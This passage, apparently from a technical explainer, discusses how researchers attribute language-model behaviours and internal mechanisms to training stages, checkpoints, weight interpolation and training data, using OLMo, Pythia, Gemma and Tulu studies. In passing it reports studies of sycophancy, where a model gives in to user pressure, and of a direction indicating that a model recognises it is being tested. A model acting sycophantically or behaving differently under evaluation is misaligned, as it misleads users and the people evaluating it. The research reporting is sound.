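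| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Developers' safety score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | Not given |
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
| RL (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

From the first and last rows alone, a researcher would know that the SORRY-Bench rate fell by 35.1 percentage points. It would be reasonable to guess that each stage contributed part of the drop. The actual split was:

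−35.1 = −36.0 + 2.3 − 1.4

SFT improved safety by more than the net gain from post-training, and DPO made the model slightly less safe. A researcher who assumed that every stage changed safety in the same direction would have ruled out the correct answer.

The later stages had small effects. On SORRY-Bench, DPO added about ten unsafe answers and RL removed about six. The increase after DPO is better supported on AILuminate, where it was roughly 50 answers, but RL raised the rate further on that benchmark. The developers' own score rose slightly after DPO and fell after RL. The direction of the later effects therefore depends on the test, but the large drop at SFT appears on both benchmarks that include the base model. Some of that drop may come from the prompt format, because Latif and colleagues used plain text for the base model and chat templates for the others.

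Knowing the topics of the training data would not have helped much. By Ettinger and colleagues' count, safety prompts made up about 5% of SFT prompts and 10% of DPO prompts. Yet DPO increased the unsafe rate on both benchmarks.

The equation may also have the wrong number of terms. Ai2 trained two versions of OLMo 3: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table follows Instruct, whose SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 8.9% on SORRY-Bench for the Think SFT checkpoint. The table's single SFT step of −36.0 points therefore combines two steps on different data, the first of −30.1 points and the second of −5.9.

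Other developers use a different order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a final SFT stage that came after RL and model merging for the largest model. Earlier checkpoints often got stuck repeating an interrupt command during terminal tasks. RL changed the form of these loops but not their frequency, and the final SFT stage cut them to below 1%. Someone who had only the finished weights and assumed that RL came last could easily have credited RL with the reduction.

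### A capability that first appeared at DPO

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether models can notice that someone has altered their activations. It is a useful example of how to support a claim about which stage produced a mechanism, because it combines checkpoints from different post-training stages with retraining.

The test comes from earlier work on Claude by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The researchers build a vector v for a concept such as "bread" much as in the French example. They take the activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words at the same layer.

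They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, and in half of the trials they add αv at that layer. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought. A judge model decides whether the answer claims a detection, and the score is:

D = P(claims detection, with injection) − P(claims detection, without injection)

A model that always answers yes scores 0. The subtraction matters for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which answered yes in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one.

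The researchers ran the test on the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B with 50 concepts. The base model and the SFT checkpoint both often claimed detections when nothing had been injected, and the SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 percentage points. After DPO, false claims fell to about 0% and the score rose to +9.8. The SFT score may be negative partly because strong injections can make a model incoherent, and the judging rules count incoherent answers as failures to detect.

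These checkpoints show that the change happened between the end of SFT and the end of DPO. But the DPO stage added new text, a new objective and more training, and any of these could have caused the change.

### Retraining to find the ingredient that mattered

For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

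Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

The researchers took 5,000 random pairs from OLMo's public DPO data and trained the SFT checkpoint on them once. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They repeated the run with different parts of DPO removed or replaced. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving far from the reference model's.

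| Training | What it tests | Score D, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Whether a short run reproduces the effect | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | Whether the comparison with the starting model matters | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | Whether the effect needs DPO's exact formula | +14.3 |
| DPO with "chosen" and "rejected" assigned at random | Whether a consistent preference matters | +0.6 |
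| DPO with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped | Whether the direction of the preference matters | −21.8 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | Whether good text is enough | −13.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, with a KL penalty | Whether staying close to the starting model is enough | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | Whether the weaker text is enough | −16.2 |
| Standard DPO on the base model | Whether the model needs SFT first | +8.4 |

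The most informative comparison is between standard DPO and the version with random labels. Both used the same prompts, responses and loss, and differed only in whether the preferences were consistent. The model trained on random labels could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. SFT on the chosen responses did not produce this ability either, so exposure to that text was not enough. The two other contrastive versions worked about as well as standard DPO. The researchers conclude that the ability comes mainly from training on a contrast between better and worse responses.

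The domain of the pairs mattered less. Leaving out any one of eight domains, such as code or safety, still gave scores of +8.3 to +14.2. Training on one domain alone gave +3.8 to +14.9. Safety alone gave the +3.8, with an uncertainty of 2.7 points, which is weak evidence that safety pairs are sufficient.

DPO did not work at every setting. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the score was −0.3. The result also depends on the measure. The official DPO checkpoint both reported an injection and named the right concept 3.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for SFT on the chosen responses. That measure doesn't subtract false claims, so it can favour a model that reports injections too readily.

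Together, the checkpoints and the retraining support the claim that DPO produced the detection ability in OLMo 3.1 32B. They don't show that only DPO could have done so, because none of the conditions applied RL directly to the SFT checkpoint. They also don't rule out SFT in general. SFT on ordinary assistant responses failed to teach OLMo detection, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used SFT on examples written for the purpose to teach models a closely related ability, identifying which sentence in a passage had altered activations.

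There is also some doubt about what DPO changed. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers added noise to the activations of the same OLMo models or set some values to zero. When asked about this disturbance, the SFT checkpoint already answered "Yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO made "Yes" less common, both for that question and for unrelated questions with no correct answer. The researchers conclude that DPO raised the model's criterion, meaning the evidence it needs to say "Yes", without lowering its sensitivity.

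This suggests that some of the ability to register a disturbance existed before DPO. But in standard signal detection theory, a stricter criterion can't turn a negative D into a positive one. DPO therefore probably also improved the detection of injected concepts, unless incoherent answers had made the SFT score too low. Asking which sentence was altered avoids part of the problem, because a general tendency to say yes can't raise the score.

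Even when the stage that produced a behaviour is known, the stage that produced its mechanism may not be. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the circuit in Gemma 3 27B, for which suitable dictionaries of internal features were public. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default, and earlier features suppress them when an injection occurs. Setting the top gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model.

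That comparison supports the claim that Google's post-training developed the gates, but it can't show which stage did. The OLMo experiments identify the stage at which the behaviour appears, but they don't show that OLMo has the same gates. To connect these findings, a researcher would need to find the circuit in OLMo's DPO checkpoint and check whether it is also in the SFT checkpoint.

### The attempt to reproduce it in Gemma

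The researchers also tried to produce the ability in Gemma 3 27B. Google has not released a checkpoint between the base and instruction-tuned models, so they applied DPO directly to the base model, using pairs from the OLMo data.

| Gemma 3 27B | Score D, in points |
|---|---|
| Base | −2.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | +4.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | +3.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −4.9 |
| Google's instruction-tuned model | +38.2 |

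The best run on Gemma closed 7.3 points of the 40.9-point gap between Google's two models, or about 18%. The closest comparison in OLMo is the run that applied DPO to the base model, which reached +8.4, against +9.8 for the official DPO checkpoint. So a short LoRA run on 5,000 pairs can reproduce most of the effect in a model whose recipe is public, which makes the shortfall in Gemma more informative.

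The result shows that contrastive training can give a Gemma base model a small ability to detect injections, but not that Google's model acquired the ability that way. The researchers suggest that Google's full recipe included stages or data they could not replicate. Google might have used better-suited preference pairs or much more training, or the ability might have come mainly from RL or from SFT on different examples. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

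Even if a DPO run had closed the gap and reached +38.2, it would have shown only that DPO was a possible cause, because another recipe might reach the same score. A failed attempt rules out only the data and settings the researchers tried, so it is limited evidence against DPO.

### What stage checkpoints leave mixed together

In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change in recall of information from the prompt came at SFT, so DPO shouldn't be the default explanation for new abilities across models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports 194 failures per 400 trials for the base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, also became much more accurate at SFT. The researchers caution that these results don't establish which stage formed the underlying representation.

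Some directions exist before post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that indicates whether a model is processing a test. In the OLMo models it studied, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints had nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with these at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. The paper concludes that post-training stabilized a direction the base model already had.

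Even with every checkpoint available, "the effect of DPO" can mean two things. One is the change from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint. The other, which *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses as its formal definition, is the difference between the final model and the one that training would have produced without that stage:

effect of DPO = m(SFT, DPO, RL) − m(SFT, RL)

The second model, m(SFT, RL), isn't a checkpoint from the normal training sequence, so researchers have to train it separately. Ettinger and colleagues trained one for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model. The table shows its scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

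| Training | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.8 | 57.6 |
| SFT, DPO | 48.6 | 62.7 |
| SFT, RL | 42.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 50.2 | 64.2 |

On AIME, DPO raised the score by 5.1 points when applied directly after SFT, but after RL the final model scored only 1.8 points higher than the one trained without DPO, because RL could supply most of the same gain. On GPQA, RL lowered the score by 3.1 points after SFT alone and raised it by 1.6 points after DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the developers filtered the RL data separately for each starting model, so small differences may not be reliable. The pattern still shows that a stage's effect can depend on the stages before it.

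A stage's training data also matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras generated 16 responses to each prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
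|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions went through the same sequence of methods and ended with similar diversity. A researcher who studied only Think would attribute nearly all of the loss of diversity to SFT, while one who studied only Instruct would also attribute a large share to DPO. The two versions used different data, with Think's SFT examples coming from two reasoning models and Instruct's from a wider range of sources.

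Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table therefore combines a loss of 62 points in the first round of SFT with a recovery of 24 in the second.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to the composition of the data. They ruled out the written reasoning itself as the cause by making the Think models answer without it, which did not restore diversity. But the versions also differ in their starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Isolating it would require training the same base model separately on each SFT dataset, with the same settings.

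Researchers can also hold the text fixed and change the objective. Ettinger and colleagues took an SFT checkpoint with an average benchmark score of 70.3 and continued SFT on the chosen responses from their preference data. The score fell to 64.5. DPO on pairs containing the same chosen responses raised it to 72.9. They attribute the difference to the chosen responses being weaker than text the model had already learned from, but still clearly better than the rejected ones.

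### When the order changes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built several training sequences from scratch. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Republicans and Democrats, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. They then trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths:

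- SFT
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO is a form of RL that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

On questions covered by the training data, every path amplified the imbalance. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least, especially the one with DPO before GRPO, possibly because DPO makes a model very confident. If nearly all its sampled answers are the same, their rewards barely differ and GRPO has little signal to train on.

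Liu, Xu and colleagues take the difference between the last two paths as evidence that order matters. However, they normally used balanced data for every stage except the last, so swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method received the unbalanced opinions. The two paths that end in GRPO are a cleaner comparison, because GRPO received the unbalanced data in both. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO reduced the amplification further, so the earlier stage influenced the later one.

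In another experiment, models with the same final preference responded differently to attempts to change it. The researchers took Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after two training stages and scaled down the weight changes from the second stage. Models that had favoured Republican answers after the first stage switched to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions they had previously given Democratic answers to, compared with only 1% for models that had favoured Democratic answers after both stages.

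Researchers could not have inferred these different histories from the final scores alone. They can't repeat the test on a model released only as weights, because scaling down the last stage requires the checkpoint from before that stage.

### Using a public recipe on a weight-only base

For Llama 3.1, researchers have a partial substitute for Meta's missing checkpoints. *Tulu 3* (2024) is a public post-training recipe from Ai2, which applied SFT, DPO and RL in turn to Meta's base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 released the checkpoint from each stage along with the data and training code, so researchers can study everything added after the base model, though the pretraining data is still unavailable.

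Suppose a researcher finds a direction that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to express uncertainty and that has no effect in the base model. The researcher can test that direction in the three Tulu checkpoints, then search each one for a new direction in case the Tulu models use a different one. If a working direction first appears after DPO, briefly rerunning DPO with shuffled preference labels would test whether the preferences produced it.

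A positive result would show that DPO can give this base model such a mechanism. It could also disprove a general claim. For example, if the direction appeared in Tulu after SFT, then a Llama base would not need RL to acquire it. But neither result would show when the direction arose in Meta's model, because Meta used different data and may have used different stages.

If no Tulu checkpoint has the mechanism, the cause may be something in Meta's recipe that Tulu's lacks. The researcher should first check that the Tulu models show the behaviour and that the test works on their prompts. Even then, the cause could be a dataset, an objective or more training.

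Two models can reach comparable scores through different training, as OLMo's Think and Instruct versions did for diversity, so similar performance is not evidence of a similar training history. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, notes that Tulu 3 outperformed Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks.

The Tulu checkpoints can also show whether a behaviour lasts through later stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used them to track unintended behaviours that the models had learned from SFT data. DPO and RL generally did not remove these behaviours, but sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, and the paper found no predictable pattern. A behaviour's strength in a final model is therefore a poor guide to its strength after SFT.

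Public pipelines that branch are more useful for separating the effects of different methods. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one in which separate models were trained with DPO and PPO (another RL method) after SFT. The researchers measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, on a story-writing task. SFT caused the largest drop. Branching factor then fell from 2.35 after SFT to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO, so the choice of method after SFT made little difference in that pipeline. A researcher could build similar branches on a Llama base by starting from the Tulu SFT checkpoint and changing only the next stage. Preferably, they would do this at more than one model size, since stage effects can differ with scale.

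## Studying how a mechanism forms when intermediate checkpoints are missing

Checkpoints from the end of each training stage can show which stage changed a mechanism, but not how it changed during that stage. Developmental interpretability is the study of the training process itself. According to Barez and colleagues, its questions are whether an ability arises in a sudden transition and what stages of development precede a mechanism. To answer such questions, researchers need many checkpoints from one training run, which weight-only releases lack by definition.

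The best-known result concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. For example, if "Ann Lee" appeared earlier, they make "Lee" more likely after "Ann". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, as models become able to learn from their context. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly 1–2% of the way through training for large models.

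*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three. Attention sinks, which direct attention to the first token of the text, formed later, and their timing varied much more. A researcher with only the finished models could find all these heads but couldn't tell which formed first.

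### Why the finished weights don't reveal the route

Models can end training in similar states after developing differently. He et al. trained three models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights, on the same text in the same order. The runs differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that turns the last activations into a score for each token. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 in the slowest run, 64 in the normal run and 32 in the fastest. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06, so they gave almost no sign of this difference in timing, although similar losses don't prove that the models contain the same circuits.

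*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found something similar in four runs with different random seeds. Maps of how the models responded to different tokens had much the same overall shape, including a separate cluster related to spacing. As this cluster developed, tokens split off from the main body of the map in only two of the runs.

Structures can also disappear before training ends. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked which questions made OLMo 3 7B give in to pressure from a user. Late in mid-training, the model had a recognizable pattern of vulnerable questions. The finished base model kept only 0.11 of that pattern, where 1 means the full pattern, so nobody could have reconstructed it from the base model alone.

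### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) adapted the crosscoder to compare checkpoints from one pretraining run, and used it to study how Pythia 1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable until the end of training. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of three checkpoints, taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

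To measure how much a latent matters at a checkpoint c, they estimated what would happen if they set it to zero. The indirect effect is the resulting change in:

log P(wrong verb) − log P(correct verb)

They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total over all three:

share(c) = |effect(c)| / (|effect(1B)| + |effect(4B)| + |effect(286B)|)

The table shows four of the latents, with meanings that the researchers assigned by reading the texts on which each was most active.

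| Apparent meaning | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The compound-noun latent mattered only at the middle checkpoint, so comparing the first and last checkpoints would have missed it and would also have suggested that the model relied on the "man" latent throughout. The preposition latent became important after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can keep changing internally while its accuracy is stable. More generally, Bayazit and colleagues found that detectors for particular word pieces were replaced by detectors for grammatical categories.

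Results for individual latents need more caution than the general trend. The effects are gradient-based estimates, and the shares don't distinguish latents that helped from those that hurt. The reported loss function also includes the L1 penalty, which can make a shared concept look specific to one model. Latent scaling would be a useful check on the compound-noun result.

The choice of checkpoints can remove nearly all features of one kind from an analysis. He et al. fitted one dictionary to the readout weights of Pythia 1B at 32 checkpoints and found that 24% of its features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

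Their study also shows that a model can encode information before its outputs reflect it. By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations of Pythia 6.9B whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's choice of verb was still at chance because its activations and readout were not yet aligned. A researcher who dates a mechanism from outputs alone may therefore find when the model could express the information, rather than when it first encoded it.

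Even with dense checkpoints, researchers can't always tell what causes what. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed previous-token heads through 22 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The researchers could identify the eventual head only by looking back from the end of training. Its structure and function developed too close together to tell which came first, and the paper concludes that only an intervention could settle whether the structure was necessary.

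Most public checkpoints also come from a single run per model. *Pythia* (2023) explains that training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The main phases of learning were consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes and finished with unusually low scores. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000 across seeds but in different places in the network, so timing may generalize better than location.

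Researchers should also verify the checkpoint files, because a faulty file can look like a sudden change in the model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the public Pythia 1B checkpoint for step 116,000 is wrong.

### Checkpoints from within reinforcement learning

Some fully open releases include checkpoints saved during RL. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 13 of these for OLMo 3 7B Think, from step 50 to step 1,375, using the same questions and scoring each time.

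*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, from September 2026, used stage checkpoints and checkpoints from within RL. Each prompt paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for the task paired with one name. In OLMo 2 7B, failures dropped sharply at SFT, while the accuracy of a probe for the right answer rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The researchers then tested five checkpoints from a version of OLMo 3 7B that its developers had trained with RL on code, directly from the base model. Over 2,400 steps, recall with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe's accuracy showed no trend.

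The researchers caution that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, so RL may have damaged the information as well as the model's use of it. In another of their analyses of training with a coding reward, the accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The accuracy of a probe trained once on the base model fell further, to 0.714, so part of an apparent loss can come from an outdated probe. The drop in recall is also modest. With 300 trials per checkpoint, it is about two standard errors if the trials are independent, and it comes from one training run.

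Whether a change looks gradual can depend on the measure. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same SAE features over 13 RL checkpoints and found that their average activation changed smoothly, with most of the change in about ten features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked features by importance and found that the set of top features changed often during RL, while the order stayed fairly stable during SFT. The two studies used different models and methods, and their results may be compatible, since small, smooth changes can reorder features of similar importance.

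### Interpolating between the base and final weights

With a weight-only pair, a researcher can create models that lie between the two releases:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) × W(base) + λ × W(final)

Interpolating linearly between the base and final weights gives the base model at λ = 0 and the final model at λ = 1. The model at λ = 0.5 may not resemble the model halfway through training, because training need not follow a straight line. If a weight rises from 0 to 2 during training and then falls back to 1, interpolation gives only values between 0 and 1, so a structure that depended on the value 2 may never appear in the interpolated models.

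How closely the real path follows a straight line depends on the kind of training. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's values during RL. For over 70% of the weights, the line explained more than 70% of the variation. For SFT on the same base model, it typically explained only about 40%. Interpolation is therefore a reasonable first guess for a pair of models separated only by RL, but a poor one for most base and instruction-tuned pairs, because SFT also separates them.

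Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, interpolated between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3. Accuracy on competition mathematics and answer length changed slowly at first, then rose rapidly as the interpolation coefficient λ went from 0.6 to 0.7. In the 30-billion-parameter pair, the main rise came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024 but began only at around 0.69 on a harder competition. Lan and colleagues hypothesize that interpolation approximates sampling checkpoints from a training run that turns one model into the other, but they acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen's developers used a different method. The jump therefore occurs along the line between the two models and doesn't show that reasoning emerged suddenly in training.

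Interpolated models can also be useful because they differ from real checkpoints. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used them to estimate the mix of topics in fine-tuning data. For the small language model BERT, their best average error was 0.046, compared with 0.074 when they used real checkpoints. They attribute the improvement to the interpolated path being smoother than the noisy path of real training.

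A bump or plateau in the loss along the line may reflect a training setting instead of a stage in learning. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) found that changing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, changed how the loss of image classifiers behaved there.

Interpolation can still show how a mechanism responds to the difference between two releases. If refusal appears only above λ = 0.6, then 60% of the weight change is not enough to produce it. To judge whether the curve is also informative about training, the researcher can plot the same curve for a fully open model and compare it with that model's real checkpoints.

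### Comparing model sizes or successive versions

A small finished model is not an early version of a large one, so a series of models of increasing size does not show the steps of training, even though larger models usually do more. In the study of paired names and tasks, Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended pretraining with probe accuracy near chance, while models with a billion or more reached 0.65 to 0.71. The smaller models had completed their training without acquiring a reliably detectable form of the information.

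Comparing finished models of different sizes can still suggest a hypothesis about the order in which parts of a mechanism form. Gao and Gao studied a circuit for learning made-up labels from a prompt. OLMo 2 1B learned to copy a repeated label and later to withhold a label when none had been repeated, but it never learned to retrieve the right label for a class. OLMo 2 7B learned all three. The two finished models suggest that retrieval comes last, and the 7B checkpoints confirmed this, with copying and substantial withholding present by 42 billion training tokens and retrieval by 630 billion. Without those checkpoints, it would have been just as reasonable to conclude that retrieval requires a larger model.

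Differences between successive versions, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, are harder to interpret. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints only within a run so that differences in tokenizer, data mix or objective could not explain the changes. Successive versions usually differ in several of these at once. Comparing them can show whether a mechanism recurs across releases, which is evidence that it is robust, but the differences between two releases are not changes that occurred during a single training run. If a developer did continue training from an earlier version, comparing the weights may reveal it.

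### Training a small copy

A researcher can also train a small model with a similar architecture and save as many checkpoints as needed. These checkpoints record how the small model developed, which may differ from how the original did, because the researcher has to guess the original's data and settings. In the readout experiment, changing a single learning rate shifted the timing of features fourfold but barely affected the final loss, so matching the original's performance would not confirm that the guesses were right.

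That experiment also has limits. He and colleagues trained each model once and stopped at 10 billion tokens. The readout held about 42% of the parameters in their models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models.

There is some evidence that small models develop like larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues used probes to track linguistic information, such as parts of speech, and found that its development correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across the five model sizes they studied. But all five were small, and a mechanism that needs a billion parameters won't form in any of them. The researcher should first check that the copy acquires the mechanism at all, then repeat the training run with several seeds.

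A copy's main advantage is that researchers can intervene in its training. Suppose previous-token heads always appear before induction heads in the copy. Researchers can block previous-token heads during training and see whether induction heads still form. If they don't, induction heads depend on previous-token heads in the copy under that training recipe. That the same dependence held in Llama's training is a hypothesis, which researchers could test only with Meta's checkpoints or by repeating Meta's training.

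## Tracing a mechanism to training data that was never released

Even a complete set of checkpoints doesn't show which texts produced a mechanism. Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour or to a component inside it, but it requires the training data. Without that data, some researchers have tried searching public text for examples that would explain the change in the weights, and others have tried prompting the model to reproduce its training examples. Both approaches can find text that would affect the model in a similar way to the original data, but confirming that the developer used that text requires the original data itself.

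### What data attribution computes

Measuring every example's effect by retraining without it would take one training run per example, so influence functions estimate the result from gradients. Let q be a query, meaning a text that shows the behaviour of interest, and let L be the loss. The influence of a training example z on q is:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight rises.
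- ∇L(q) is the same gradient for the query.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse gives more importance to changes in the weights that cost little on the rest of the training data.

Giving z a little extra weight ε in training moves the model's weights by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), which changes the loss on q by about −ε × influence(z, q). Removing z from a dataset of n examples raises the loss on q by about influence(z, q)/n, so a positive score means z helped the model produce q. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention. Many other papers put a minus sign in front of the score because they report the effect of adding weight to z, so a researcher should check the convention before ranking examples.

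The query can also be a mechanism. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on q with the activation h along a direction d. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means z strengthens the direction, the formula becomes:

influence(z, d) = −∇(h · d)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With only Llama's weights, a researcher can compute the gradient for the query or the direction. Computing ∇L(z) for a training example z also requires the text of z, because the model has to be run on it. The Hessian is an average over the training data too, but a researcher can estimate it roughly from other text.

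The formula gives any text z a score, whether or not z was in the training set. A high score predicts that training on z would encourage the behaviour, but it is not evidence that the developer trained on anything like z.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which language models rarely reach. Because H is far too large to compute for such models, researchers approximate it. The crudest approximation ignores the curvature and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a more accurate approximation, estimates the curvature layer by layer.

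### What researchers have traced in public data

The simplest kind of tracing is a text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages of a model's response that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the system found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, word for word in the post-training data.

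Liu and colleagues warn against reading such matches as causes. The model might have written the same line without that document, having learned the formula from many others. Exact search also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks up the long matches that OLMoTrace relies on. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source.

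Influence functions don't require matching words, but their accuracy varies widely. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT-2-style models, one on the full corpus and the other on a version without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were its likely source, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top. The table shows the best result among three influence methods for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

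| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | Up to 35% in one corpus, 26% in Wikipedia |

For "himself" and "herself", an ordinary keyword search found the removed sentences every time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Each query in these rankings also used a correct sentence and a matching incorrect one, a pair that a researcher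 studying free text usually won't have.

Retraining gives firmer evidence. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) scored Pythia's training samples by their influence on each induction head, using only that head's weights. They studied four models of 14 to 160 million parameters during the part of training when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating those samples made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. The most influential samples were often repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX and strings of gibberish.

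This experiment supports the limited claim that the repetitive text affected when the heads formed. The heads did not come from any small set of documents. They eventually reached a similar strength without the influential samples, and they continued to develop even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples during the critical period.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text to training raised the induction-head score from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. None of the added text came from Pythia's original corpus. Someone without the corpus could have run the same experiment, seen the heads strengthen and concluded that Pythia had learned from such files.

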